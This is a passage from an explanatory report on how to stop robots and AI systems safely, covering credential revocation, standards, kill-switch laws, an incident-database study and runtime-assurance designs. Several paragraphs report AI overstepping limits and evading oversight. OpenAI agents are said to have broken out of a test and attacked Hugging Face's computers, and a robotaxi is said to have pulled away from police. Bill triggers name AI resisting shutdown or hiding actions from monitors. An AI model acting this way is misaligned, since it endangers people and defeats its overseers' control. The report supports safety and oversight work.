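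The draft describes checking whether an issuer has revoked a certificate as a typical part of validating it, using either a list of revoked certificates or an online service. If the control system makes this check impossible, a local list of blocked certificates or a short certificate lifetime can compensate. CENELEC adds that short lifetimes can create significant operational problems. This is the tradeoff calculated earlier for tokens, but the draft gives no figure for a reasonable lifetime.

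These rules also depend on a component's security level, which runs from 1 (protection against casual misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled, well-funded attackers). Components are required to authenticate other devices and validate their certificates only at level 2 and above. A motor controller that meets only level 1 may therefore accept commands without checking which device sent them. Revoking that device's certificate might not affect the motors, so a buyer who plans to rely on revocation should first ask which level the controller meets.

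The IEC technical specification *Safety of machinery* (TS 63074, 2023) identifies the parts of the IEC 62443 series that are relevant to a machine's safety-related controls. It covers security threats and vulnerabilities that can leave a machine unable to operate safely. A badly timed revocation by the rightful owner can have the same effect as an attack, and a manufacturer could analyse it in the same way.

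### The immobiliser precedent

Car makers faced a similar problem with immobilisers, which prevent a thief from driving a car away. UN Regulation No. 116 set international rules for these devices (an older version is on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database). An immobiliser may cut circuits such as the starter motor or fuel supply, or electronically block a control unit that the car needs to drive.

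The immobiliser must not be able to switch on while the ignition key is in the engine-running position. The regulation makes exceptions for ambulances, fire engines and police vehicles, and for engines that power machinery mounted on the vehicle, but only when the vehicle is standing still with its parking brake on. In normal use, an immobiliser can prevent a car from starting but can't interrupt a journey.

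The rules on timing follow the same logic. If a driver switches off the immobiliser by remote control and nobody then tries to start the car, the immobiliser must switch itself back on within five minutes. Permission to start the car therefore works much like a five-minute token, except that it can expire only before the journey. If the car needed a valid token throughout the journey and could not renew it, the engine would cut out after five minutes, or about 8 km at 100 km/h.

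An immobiliser also must not apply the vehicle's brakes, and with one exception for air-operated brakes, it must not prevent their release. Equivalent rules for a robot would forbid a revocation from locking its joints in mid-stride or keeping a rescuer from freeing them. The regulation also requires that even a malfunctioning immobiliser not impair the vehicle's safe operation. Applied to robots, this would forbid a design in which a crashed licence server makes a walking machine fall.

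Under the immobiliser rule, the device can't stop the car once a thief has the engine running. Regulators presumably accepted this because a car that loses its engine in fast traffic can endanger several people, while a theft mostly costs the owner money. But a hijacked robot that keeps moving toward someone can injure that person, and it has no driver who can brake. An owner who applies the same rule to a robot's credentials therefore needs another way to stop its motion, and the emergency stop is the obvious one.

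A robot also has no ignition key, so its designers would have to define when it counts as running. Walking clearly counts, and standing still with a box should too, because the robot still has to put the box down. Digit standing with empty hands and nobody nearby is the closest equivalent of a parked car.

Regulators are now working on a similar question for automated cars. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, records that UN Regulation No. 162 took over the provisions on immobilisers in 2021 and gained provisions for digital keys in 2022. In early 2026, the Netherlands submitted a proposal to adapt the regulation to automated vehicles, including those without a driver's controls or a traditional ignition. It contains exemptions for remote-controlled parking and manoeuvring. A robotaxi waiting at a red light is stationary but still in the middle of a trip, so a rule based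 only on speed could immobilise it at the junction.

### A standard for robots that balance

These rules do not specify how a robot that falls without power should stop. ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for such robots. *Robotics*, ISO's public page for the draft, defines them as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes humanoids, four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels.

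Work on the standard began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a member of the working group. On that schedule, ISO would publish it around the middle of 2028. In January 2026, *Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026) still described the text as a working draft. By mid-2026, the responsible ISO committee was reviewing it as a committee draft. A broader round of comments and voting comes next, followed by final approval. A European project to adopt the standard began on 9 January 2026, according to *Robotics*, an entry from the German standards body DIN.

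The scope covers all significant hazards when people use the robot as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. The abstract doesn't list those hazards, so outsiders can't yet tell whether they will include a lost link or a revoked credential.

Even then, they may not get a prescribed response. Novanta reports that the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Such a rule might require that a robot not fall onto anyone outside a stated distance after losing its link, but let the manufacturer decide whether it stands still, kneels or walks to a clear spot. This makes sense while the technology is changing quickly, but it makes compliance harder to prove, because the manufacturer would have to show that the outcome holds across many poses and speeds. Long and colleagues did this only in simulation.

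An emergency stop must end with the power off, but a humanoid needs power to stand. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, could settle this conflict, which is one of those Ding and colleagues identified. Under ISO's system, a safety standard for a particular group of machines takes precedence over a general one like ISO 13850 where the two differ. ISO 10218 has that status for industrial robots, and ISO 25785-1 appears to be the same kind of standard. It could therefore permit a balancing robot to end an emergency stop standing with its motors on. Whether the committee intends this isn't public.

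Sharif, who founded the robot safety company 3Laws, argues that legged robots fit neither the standards for fenced robot cells nor those for driverless trucks, because neither covers hazards such as falling or recovering balance. He would replace fixed fences with safety zones that software adjusts as people and robots move. If a server calculates these zones, they need their own fallback for when the connection is lost.

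The draft applies only to industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not have covered the humanoid robots that fell at the Beijing conference and on stage in Taipei. For homes and other non-industrial settings, ISO refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, including remotely. The remotely controlled ones lose all guidance when the link fails, so the draft leaves out some of the machines for which a lost connection matters most.

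Even for factory use, the draft covers only the robot itself, and ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into a workplace. Some of the hardest questions about revocation, such as how far people should stay from a robot whose permission may end at any moment, depend on the workplace as much as on the robot.

### What the manufacturer still has to decide

Suppose Digit's owner revokes its credential while it is carrying a box past a worker. The standards and drafts above cover some of the questions this raises. The table omits ISO 25785-1, whose requirements are not yet public.

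| Question | Closest rule | What remains for the risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| May the revocation disable the emergency stop? | No, because the stop has to be available at all times (ISO 13850, 2006 edition) | How to keep the stop independent of any login |
| May it take away the ability to hold or lower the box? | It should not, if that function is essential (IEC 62443-3-3) | Which functions are essential |
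| May the robot complete its delivery? | A normal stop should not unintentionally release the load (ISO 10218) | Where the box may go, and how long that may take |
| May the robot refuse a remote stop command because the sender's certificate has expired? | Authentication must not prevent local emergency actions (draft guidance for IEC 62443-4-2) | Whether remote commands deserve the same treatment |
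| How soon must the revocation reach the robot? | Short certificate lifetimes can compensate for missing revocation checks (same draft) | The lifetime itself |
| May the robot restart when its access returns? | Not after an emergency stop, until somebody resets it (ISO 13850, 2006 edition) | Whether a revocation also needs a manual reset |

The decisions in the last column affect one another, so a manufacturer can't make them one at a time. Take the certificate lifetime. If the risk assessment concludes that a robot may travel at most a distance d after its owner revokes its access, the formula given earlier can be rearranged to give the longest acceptable lifetime:

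L = d/v − P

Here v is the robot's speed and P is the time the revocation needs to reach every server. With a limit of 10 m, a speed of 1 m/s and a delay of 5 seconds, the certificate may last only 5 seconds. A robot that renews it halfway through its lifetime could lose its authority in any outage longer than 2.5 seconds, which would make it nearly unusable on an ordinary wireless network. At the reduced speed of 250 mm/s, the same limit allows a lifetime of 35 seconds, and the robot could keep its authority through an outage of 17.5 seconds. A manufacturer could therefore have the robot slow down when its connection becomes unreliable and let it use longer-lived certificates only at that speed.

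## Who may order a shutdown, and what does the law require?

Technical standards describe how a machine should stop, but they don't settle who has the right to stop it. Suppose the robot Digit is carrying a box toward a warehouse worker while a model on another company's servers plans its route. The worker can press the red stop button, her employer can take the robot off the network, and the manufacturer may be able to disable it through its own software. The company that runs the model can refuse the robot's requests. A government can order any of them to act, but usually can't stop the robot directly.

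In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that the phrase "kill switch" hides four separate questions. The first is what it is technically possible to interrupt, and this is the only one an engineer answers by building a perfect off switch. The others are who has the authority to interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts in the decision.

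### Who holds which switch

Perez lists six places to halt a software agent: the model's output, the agent's connections to tools and services, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors in those servers, and the electricity supply. Different firms usually control them, and stopping one can leave the others running. With a robot, a person standing next to it can often also cut the power to its motors.

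| Who | Usual switch | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Person beside the machine | Emergency-stop button | Other robots, or tasks this one has started elsewhere |
| Operator or owner | Fleet software, site network, the robot's credentials | A robot that carries on without its link |
| Manufacturer | Service accounts, software updates, certificates | A robot that is offline |
| Model provider | API keys and model servers | A model that runs on board |
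| State | Permits, recalls and orders | Anything, until somebody carries out the order |

The worker sees the danger first, but she can stop only one robot with her button. The model provider could cut off a thousand, though it may not know where any of them are or what they are holding.

People may fail to press a stop button even when anyone is allowed to use it. Perez describes an accident at a railway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without using the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Passers-by may hesitate even longer to stop a humanoid robot, because they may not know whether it will fall.

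### Europe's stop button

The EU AI Act goes further than most laws by requiring companies that supply high-risk AI systems to build them so that the person overseeing them can halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure (Article 14(4)(e)). This duty does not apply yet, because the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act doesn't treat every robot as high-risk, so a manufacturer first has to work out whether its machine qualifies.

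The Act does not define "safe state". The term is still useful for robots, because a button that drops a humanoid onto the person who pressed it would be hard to defend, as would a network cut that leaves an arm moving. But the term leaves unclear how long a robot may take to reach a safe state, and whether standing with the motors on counts as one.

Other articles divide the duty to act among several parties. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and must inform the supplier and the national authority. The supplier must correct the problem, which can mean disabling the system. The authority can require a withdrawal or a recall, and the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system already in use. The supplier of a system that breaks the rules has at most fifteen working days to comply, which may suit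 a faulty product line but is too slow to protect someone in immediate danger from a robot.

Perez objects that no public authority may use the stop button and that nobody has to confirm that a system has stopped. For robots, the second objection is stronger than the first. An official in another city can't see whether a robot is holding a patient or standing on a staircase, so there is a good case for leaving the button to people on the spot. But a supplier that disables a fleet should have to check that every robot has received the command and come to rest, particularly if some were offline.

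The duties can also move to a company that controls less of the system. If a warehouse firm buys a high-risk robot and substantially modifies it, the firm takes on the supplier's duties for that robot under Article 25, even if the original company still runs the model on its own servers. The original company must then cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but the Act ties this mainly to showing that the robot meets the rules. The warehouse firm would need to secure help with stopping the robot in an emergency through its contract.

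The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power could take a planning model away from every robot that relies on it, but the power comes with no rule about what those robots should do next.

### Laws that already reach machines

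Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Only three of those seven apply to a system while it is running: the EU AI Act, an older Korean law on information technology, and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because so many agencies share the power and no dedicated body supports it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and suppliers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and also lets the authorities order a suspension.

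Perez's survey understates how much law applies to robots because it leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving. In Texas, for instance, the responsible department must suspend, cancel or restrict a driverless vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is not in safe condition. In 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing. China used a similar power when it halted new robotaxi permits.

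Suspending a permit is a slow way to stop a robotaxi, though, because it orders the company to stop operating but sends no signal to the car. A car in the middle of a trip stops only when the company acts, so the regulator depends on the company's own means of bringing it to a safe place. Most warehouse and household robots don't need an operating permit, so a regulator has nothing comparable to suspend.

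### The House bill

According to Perez, no American law written specifically for AI lets anyone halt a running system. On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to change this. They present it as a way to control AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

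The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The bill's definition of an AI system includes hardware that operates autonomously, so a robot could count in principle. Three conditions then exclude most robots:

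- The system's development must have used more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices.
- The company must offer it to others through an API, a hosted service or a similar mechanism.
- The company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The bill would apply indirectly to a robot whose planner runs on a large provider's servers. The provider would have to be able to switch off the planner, but nobody would have to show that the robot then stops safely. The bill would probably not cover a robot with a small model on board. Rep. Ted Lieu said, according to an article on his office's website, that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A closed model installed on a customer's robot is a harder case because it is unclear whether a download counts as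 a "similar mechanism". The Secretary would revise the definitions within 90 days and then every year, so the bill's reach could change.

Under the bill, an emergency order could follow if a system's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. A humanoid robot that fell on one worker would not meet this test. An order could also follow if a system interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction, hid its actions from a monitor, or pursued a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The last condition could cover some robot failures that hurt nobody, provided the robot's model meets the bill's other criteria. None of these grounds applies to incidents during structured testing.

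A company that received a shutdown order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The bill doesn't require the company to notify users before the shutdown. A robot that gets its actions from a server can run out of commands within a second, before anyone could read a notice sent at the time of the shutdown.

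The bill would require the Secretary to consider graduated measures when writing the rules. One that would help is moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. For a robot, that could mean switching to a simpler onboard model. Another listed measure, throttling, slows the model down. As with the slowed GPU described earlier, this can be worse for a robot than a shutdown.

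Few companies would defy an order, because disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so each day of defiance could cost it about two weeks of that revenue. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and a request left unanswered for five days would count as refused. It could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

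### The Senate and California

A separate proposal from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the companies decide whether to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy describes the proposal, called the AI Emergency Button Act, as applying to models, so it's unclear from his description whether a robot with its own model would need a switch for the model, the body, both, or neither.

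Press reports differ on what happened to Kennedy's bill. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Senator Rand Paul "officially killed" Kennedy's attempt. Anews reports only that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and that Paul objected. One objection blocks that shortcut, but the Senate can still take up the bill in the ordinary way. The bill's prospects were already poor. A day earlier, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for a vote on this or two other AI bills. By early October, neither Kennedy's bill nor the House bill had become law.

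California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that directs state officials to report by 16 November on whether an AI kill switch is feasible, but does not impose one (The Korea Times, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). The recommendations should also cover how effective the proposed changes to state law would be (La Nación, *Oficial y confirmado*, 2026). Five days later, Newsom announced the experts who would help carry out the order (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

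The order revives parts of S.B. 1047, a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model's training, the model itself and every version under their control, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. It might not have covered a model on a customer's robot, because the developer may no longer control that copy.

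The new proposal concerns frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. An independent organisation would keep checking that the switch worked, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). These checks would be useful, but their value for robots would depend on what the organisation tested. A switch could halt a model in the data centre but cause robots that depended on it to freeze in doorways or drop their loads.

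### Objections to a mandate

Paul objected that an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. He wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Paul's concern about breadth is reasonable, and the House bill's thresholds partly address it. But they measure money and computing power, which are poor guides to physical danger. Even a cheap model can hurt someone if it is in a 70 kg humanoid.

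TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the House bill raises concerns about business continuity, since a company's operations may depend on a model that the government orders its provider to shut down. A robot's owner would have to pay for a fallback that might never be needed. That cost seems justified for a machine that works near people, since an ordinary outage could also leave it without its planner.

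DW reports concerns that future models could bypass a kill switch, and notes that a switch in a released product would not stop a model still in testing. An incident in July 2026 supports the second point. OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and compromised the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. Until then, even a perfect kill switch at OpenAI would not have helped against the attack, because nobody there knew that its agents were responsible.

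A misbehaving robot is easier to identify than a misbehaving software agent because bystanders can see which machine is moving. This is one reason to put the first switch on the robot's body, whatever the law requires of the company that made its model.

### What 1,213 incidents show

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify 1,400 incidents, then excluded those in which AI played only a minor part. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as stopping the system.

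In 340 of the 972 cases, a usable stop was available but nobody used it, so fewer than 80% of the systems lacked one. The table separates the cases of unused stops from those in which something was missing. It also compares the whole collection with the 120 incidents in which a system, such as a self-driving car, patrolling robot or software agent, pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision. Perez doesn't give the first two figures for this smaller group directly, but they follow from his percentages and totals.

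| Outcome | All 1,213 incidents | The 120 with autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 (20%) | 38 (32%) |
| A stop was available but unused | 340 (28%) | 47 (39%) |
| The technology to stop it was missing | 126 (10%) | 30 (25%) |
| The legal authority to stop it was missing | 506 (42%) | 5 (4%) |

Perez emphasises that when an autonomous system lacked a stop, the missing piece was usually technical, as it was in 30 of 35 cases. More switches would have helped in those 30. But in the largest group, 47 cases, a stop existed and nobody used it. Those cases, including the escalator in Somerville, needed someone with the knowledge and willingness to use the switch.

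Perez also uses "technology" broadly enough to include hazard detection. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall, and a Tesla driver died after the car's driver-assistance system failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Perez classifies both machines as lacking the technology to stop, because neither could detect the hazard in time. But the Tesla had a brake pedal and a driver. It lacked the ability to detect the need to stop, which a better kill switch would not have supplied.

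There is little evidence specifically about robots. Among the 30 autonomous systems that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles and 8 were robots. Perez also found a technical gap in 51 incidents of physical harm, but 18 of those involved chatbots and similar programs, mostly cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of cases, but on whether a stop would have been feasible in only 60%. Some of that agreement would have arisen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

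κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.32 for feasibility, which implies that chance would have produced agreement in about 41% of cases. He settled disagreements about autonomous systems and physical harm himself. He rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. He gives no agreement figure for the choice between missing technology and missing authority, so the split between them is less certain than the precise totals suggest.

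The database can't be used to measure how often kill switches work, either. If a worker presses the red button before a robot reaches her, the event will rarely make the news, so a collection of reported harms underrepresents successful stops. The data on who stopped the 241 systems are more reliable. Built-in technical cut-offs stopped only 32 of them, and a company, platform, court or agency stopped the rest.

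Only two of the 1,213 incidents appeared to involve a system resisting a stop. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022. An officer at the roadside would have had difficulty telling whether the car was driving away to avoid the stop or moving to a safer place to pull over. Officers need a way to command the car to stay where it is.

### When the switch is the danger

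A remote switch gives power to whoever controls it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic publicly released its Claude Fable 5 model, the American government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using it or a related model, Claude Mythos 5. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding, according to Perez. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after the company trained a filter to block the known bypass.

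The government used export rules, not a law on stopping AI, and the order affected far more people than it named. Nothing indicates that robots depended on either model. But if a hospital in Ohio had used one of them to plan its delivery robots' routes, it would have lost that planner for up to 19 days, even though the rule was about foreigners. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

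A supplier that can disable a robot remotely could misuse the switch without any order, for example over an unpaid bill or a disputed contract, perhaps while the robot is carrying something. The customer's contract should therefore at least prohibit disabling a robot mid-task for commercial reasons.

An impostor could send the command instead, and Perez warns that every additional party authorized to stop a system gives attackers another identity to imitate. The lenient checks suggested earlier for stop commands suit a single machine, but a command to a whole fleet needs much stricter ones. If a forged order stopped 10,000 humanoids, about 360 would fail to stop upright at the 3.6% failure rate that Long and colleagues' controller had in simulation.

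Perez would let a public agency order infrastructure companies to interrupt an AI agent when serious harm is imminent. Each order should identify the activity to stop, give reasons, avoid disrupting other users, and expire after a short period unless the agency shows it is still needed. It should also state the conditions for restarting and who decides whether they have been met. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would give companies a right of appeal, but its emergency orders have no expiry date, and it sets no conditions for switching a model back on.

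## How can both kinds of shutdown be combined in one design?

Whoever has the right to stop a robot still needs a switch that suits the situation. The table compares the four cuts, using the delays and outcomes from the earlier sections.

| | Credential revocation | Network cut | Activation-level shutdown | Motor power removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Seconds to 23 minutes, plus any remaining token lifetime | Until a watchdog trips or stored commands run out; possibly never with an onboard model | Microseconds for a chip trigger, seconds for a program | A fraction of a second |
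| Needs a working link | Yes, unless the token expires by itself | No | Only for a remote command | Only for a remote command |
| Effect on an onboard model | None, unless the robot's software checks the credential | None | Halts it or changes its output | It may keep computing but can't move the joints |
| State left behind | Often standing, perhaps still holding a load | Still working, or in a preset fallback | Last command still in force, or unpredictable movement | Limp or braked; a humanoid falls |
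| Recovery | New credential, sometimes a technician on site | Restore the link | Restart and check the model | Manual reset, and lifting a fallen robot |
| False triggers | Expired certificates, outages at the issuer | Any gap in wireless coverage | Crashes, false alarms from a monitor | An accidental press, a broken cable |

A good design can use both kinds of shutdown, with a simple onboard controller running the motors in between. The system first revokes the robot's permission to start new work and hands the motors to that controller. It halts the model and cuts motor power only after the robot has reached a posture it can hold without power. This sequence is useful because revocation is gentle but slow, and cutting power right away would make a humanoid fall.

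### A simple controller in reserve

Aircraft engineers already have a method for such a handover, called runtime assurance. It lets a complex controller that nobody can fully verify run a machine, as long as a simpler, verified controller can take over. A monitor checks at every step whether the machine is about to cross a limit, and if so, a switch gives control to the simpler controller.

The best-known form is the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using Simplex alongside testing and verification, because they can't anticipate everything a learned controller will meet in use.

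The monitor has to switch early, because a backup that takes over from a toppling robot may be unable to save it. Engineers therefore work out a region R, the set of states from which the backup can still recover. At each step, the monitor predicts the state x′ that the machine will reach after a short time T if the complex controller stays in charge:

- If x′ lies inside R, the complex controller keeps control.
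- If x′ lies outside R, the backup takes over now.

ASTM F3269 is an aviation standard that applies this idea to drones. The 2021 edition describes a safety monitor that disengages a complex function and starts a recovery function when the complex function works incorrectly or drives the aircraft toward an unsafe state (ASTM, 2021). Nagarajan and Kannan's group wrote their explanation of the standard while the committee was still voting on that edition, so some details may have changed.

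According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, the switch and the backup need the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. The designers also have to check that every condition in which the complex function may operate has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the machine safe. If either is missing, the designers have to develop it or forbid operation in that condition.

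The coverage rule would restrict humanoids considerably. The G1's stopping controller in the earlier experiment became unreliable above 2 to 3 m/s, so a robot that relied on it should not run faster than that, even if its neural network can. The robot should also stay off stairs if nobody has tested its stopping controller on them.

Runtime assurance normally returns control once the machine has recovered, with a margin so that the two controllers don't alternate rapidly. In a shutdown, however, the model should not regain control of the motors until a person has reset the robot.

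### An experiment on a delivery robot

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex system on a wheeled robot built for city navigation. In their imagined scenario, the robot delivers parcels along a pavement and must stay within 1 m of its planned path. The backup was a simple steering rule that aims for a point further along the path. It had two versions, a slower one that could recover from more situations and a faster one. Verifying one version took about 100 minutes of computation.

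They then injected faults while the robot followed circular paths at about 1 m/s. In their simulations, the fault reversed the direction of every turn, so the main controller steered away from the path. The robot made a new decision every 0.05 seconds, and the researchers varied how far ahead the monitor looked. The table shows their results on the physical robot, added up across three degrees of curvature and three arrangements of the backups.

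| How far ahead the monitor looked | Interventions by the backup | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

Looking 0.05 seconds ahead kept every run within the limit in an idealised simulation, but it let the real robot stray by more than 11 m. The proof covered a mathematical model of the robot that left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. A "verified" backup is only as reliable as the model used to verify it, so buyers have reason to ask how the maker tested it on the physical robot.

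The drawback of looking further ahead is that the backup takes over when the main controller might still have recovered. In a more realistic simulation, a 0.75-second horizon kept the robot within about half a metre of the path, so the monitor was intervening with roughly half the permitted width unused. All three violations with a 0.5-second horizon came from the arrangement that could switch between the two backups, so having more backups did not automatically make the robot safer.

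Over 81,749 decisions, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, well within the 50 milliseconds between decisions. A humanoid's balance controller that runs 1,000 times a second has only 1 millisecond between updates, so a 4.13-millisecond check would make it miss several.

Jäger and colleagues then had the robot driven by a neural network trained on recordings of a person driving it. In three runs on an urban track, the backup took over once per run, for about a second at most, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 m. The results are encouraging, but three runs are few, and the backup was designed to return the robot to its path, not to shut it down.

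The method will also be hard to extend to a walking robot. Two numbers describe the delivery robot's error: its distance from the path and its angle to it. If engineers divide the range of each into 50 steps, they have 2,500 cases to check. A humanoid with 29 joints has at least 58 numbers, an angle and a speed for each joint, so the same grid would have more than 10⁹⁸ cases. Researchers on humanoids have instead trained neural networks to estimate from which states a stop will succeed, but this approach lacks the proof that made the backup attractive.

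### A stop that shares no parts

A backup controller may fail along with the main controller if both use the same battery, sensor or radio. Drone regulators address this with a flight termination system, which ends the flight, typically by cutting the motors, if nothing else has brought the aircraft back.

EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022), from the European aviation safety agency, sets out how to separate such a system from the rest of a drone:

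- The termination signal has its own receiver on board, its own control unit on the ground and its own frequency band.
- If the system triggers itself, for example when the drone leaves its permitted area, it uses different position sensors from the ones that guide the flight.
- The two systems may share a power supply, because a drone that loses power simply crashes inside the permitted area. But a wrong voltage or reversed polarity must not disable the termination system and let the drone fly away.

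The sharing exception would be a mistake on a humanoid, because its fallback needs power to keep it standing.

EASA shows what the separation achieves with a short calculation. In a lower-risk operation, it assumes that a drone heads out of its permitted area less than once in 1,000 flight hours. If the termination system fails less than once in 100 times, the drone reaches the area beyond the safety buffer at a rate of less than

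10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that one escape in ten has a cause that also disables the termination system, such as a shared antenna. The rate then rises to

10⁻³ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴,

about eleven times the original figure. Making the termination system itself perfect would hardly help, since almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared part.

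The American aviation regulator calls for more reliable shutdown systems on rockets that could do more damage. Under its guidance in the Federal Register (2025), a rocket needs a highly reliable flight safety system if a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 expected casualties outside controlled areas. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a less reliable system is enough. Robot makers could use a similar scale, with stricter demands on a humanoid in a hospital corridor than on a slow cart behind a fence.

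### Revoking a licence in mid-task

Suppose a 70 kg humanoid is walking through a warehouse at 1 m/s, carrying a 10 kg box 1.2 m above the floor, when its owner revokes its licence to work. The licence is a token that lasts 30 seconds, and the robot renews it every 15. A server also immediately notifies the robot that the licence has been revoked. The robot has the separate permissions suggested earlier, so it can still finish safely without the licence.

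The sequence below and its time limits are based on design reasoning. The limits are starting points for tests and don't come from measurements on a real robot. Times are counted from when the robot receives the revocation message.

| Step | Time limit | Latest finish | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new tasks | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | Hand over anyway |
| Hand over to the onboard fallback and come to a stand | 2 s | 2.5 s | Damp the joints and sink to the floor |
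| Set down the box | 8 s | 10.5 s | Kneel with the box and release it from there |
| Kneel | 4 s | 14.5 s | Cut power if the area is clear; otherwise stand still and call for help |
| Halt the model | 1 s | 15.5 s | Cut power to the model's computer |
| Remove motor power | 0.5 s | 16 s | A second switch in the supply line opens |

The order of steps matters most when the fallback takes over the motors. From then on, the rest of the model's action chunk has no effect, so the model can't move the robot even while it is still running. This gives the fallback time to handle the box without rushing. The model is halted only once the robot is on its knees, because killing one program can disturb others on the same computer, perhaps including the one that keeps the robot upright.

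If the first step takes its full half second and the fallback then brakes the robot normally, the robot travels about 0.85 m. The owner should plan clearances for 2.5 m, the distance the robot would travel if it kept walking at full speed until the second limit expired.

Lowering the box at 0.2 m/s takes 6 seconds, which leaves 2 seconds to check the floor and let go. The ten seconds considered earlier for the whole safe finish would therefore be too short for this robot. If the robot can't find clear floor, it kneels and releases the box from perhaps 0.5 m, so the box lands with 49 joules of energy instead of the 118 it would have from chest height.

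The closest published model for such a sequence is Spot's link-loss timer, described in the first section, which starts each action at a set time. In Boston Dynamics' example, the motors switch off ten seconds after the robot begins its return, so a robot more than ten seconds' walk from home won't get there. The humanoid's sequence instead starts each step as soon as the previous one is complete and uses the time limits only as maximums.

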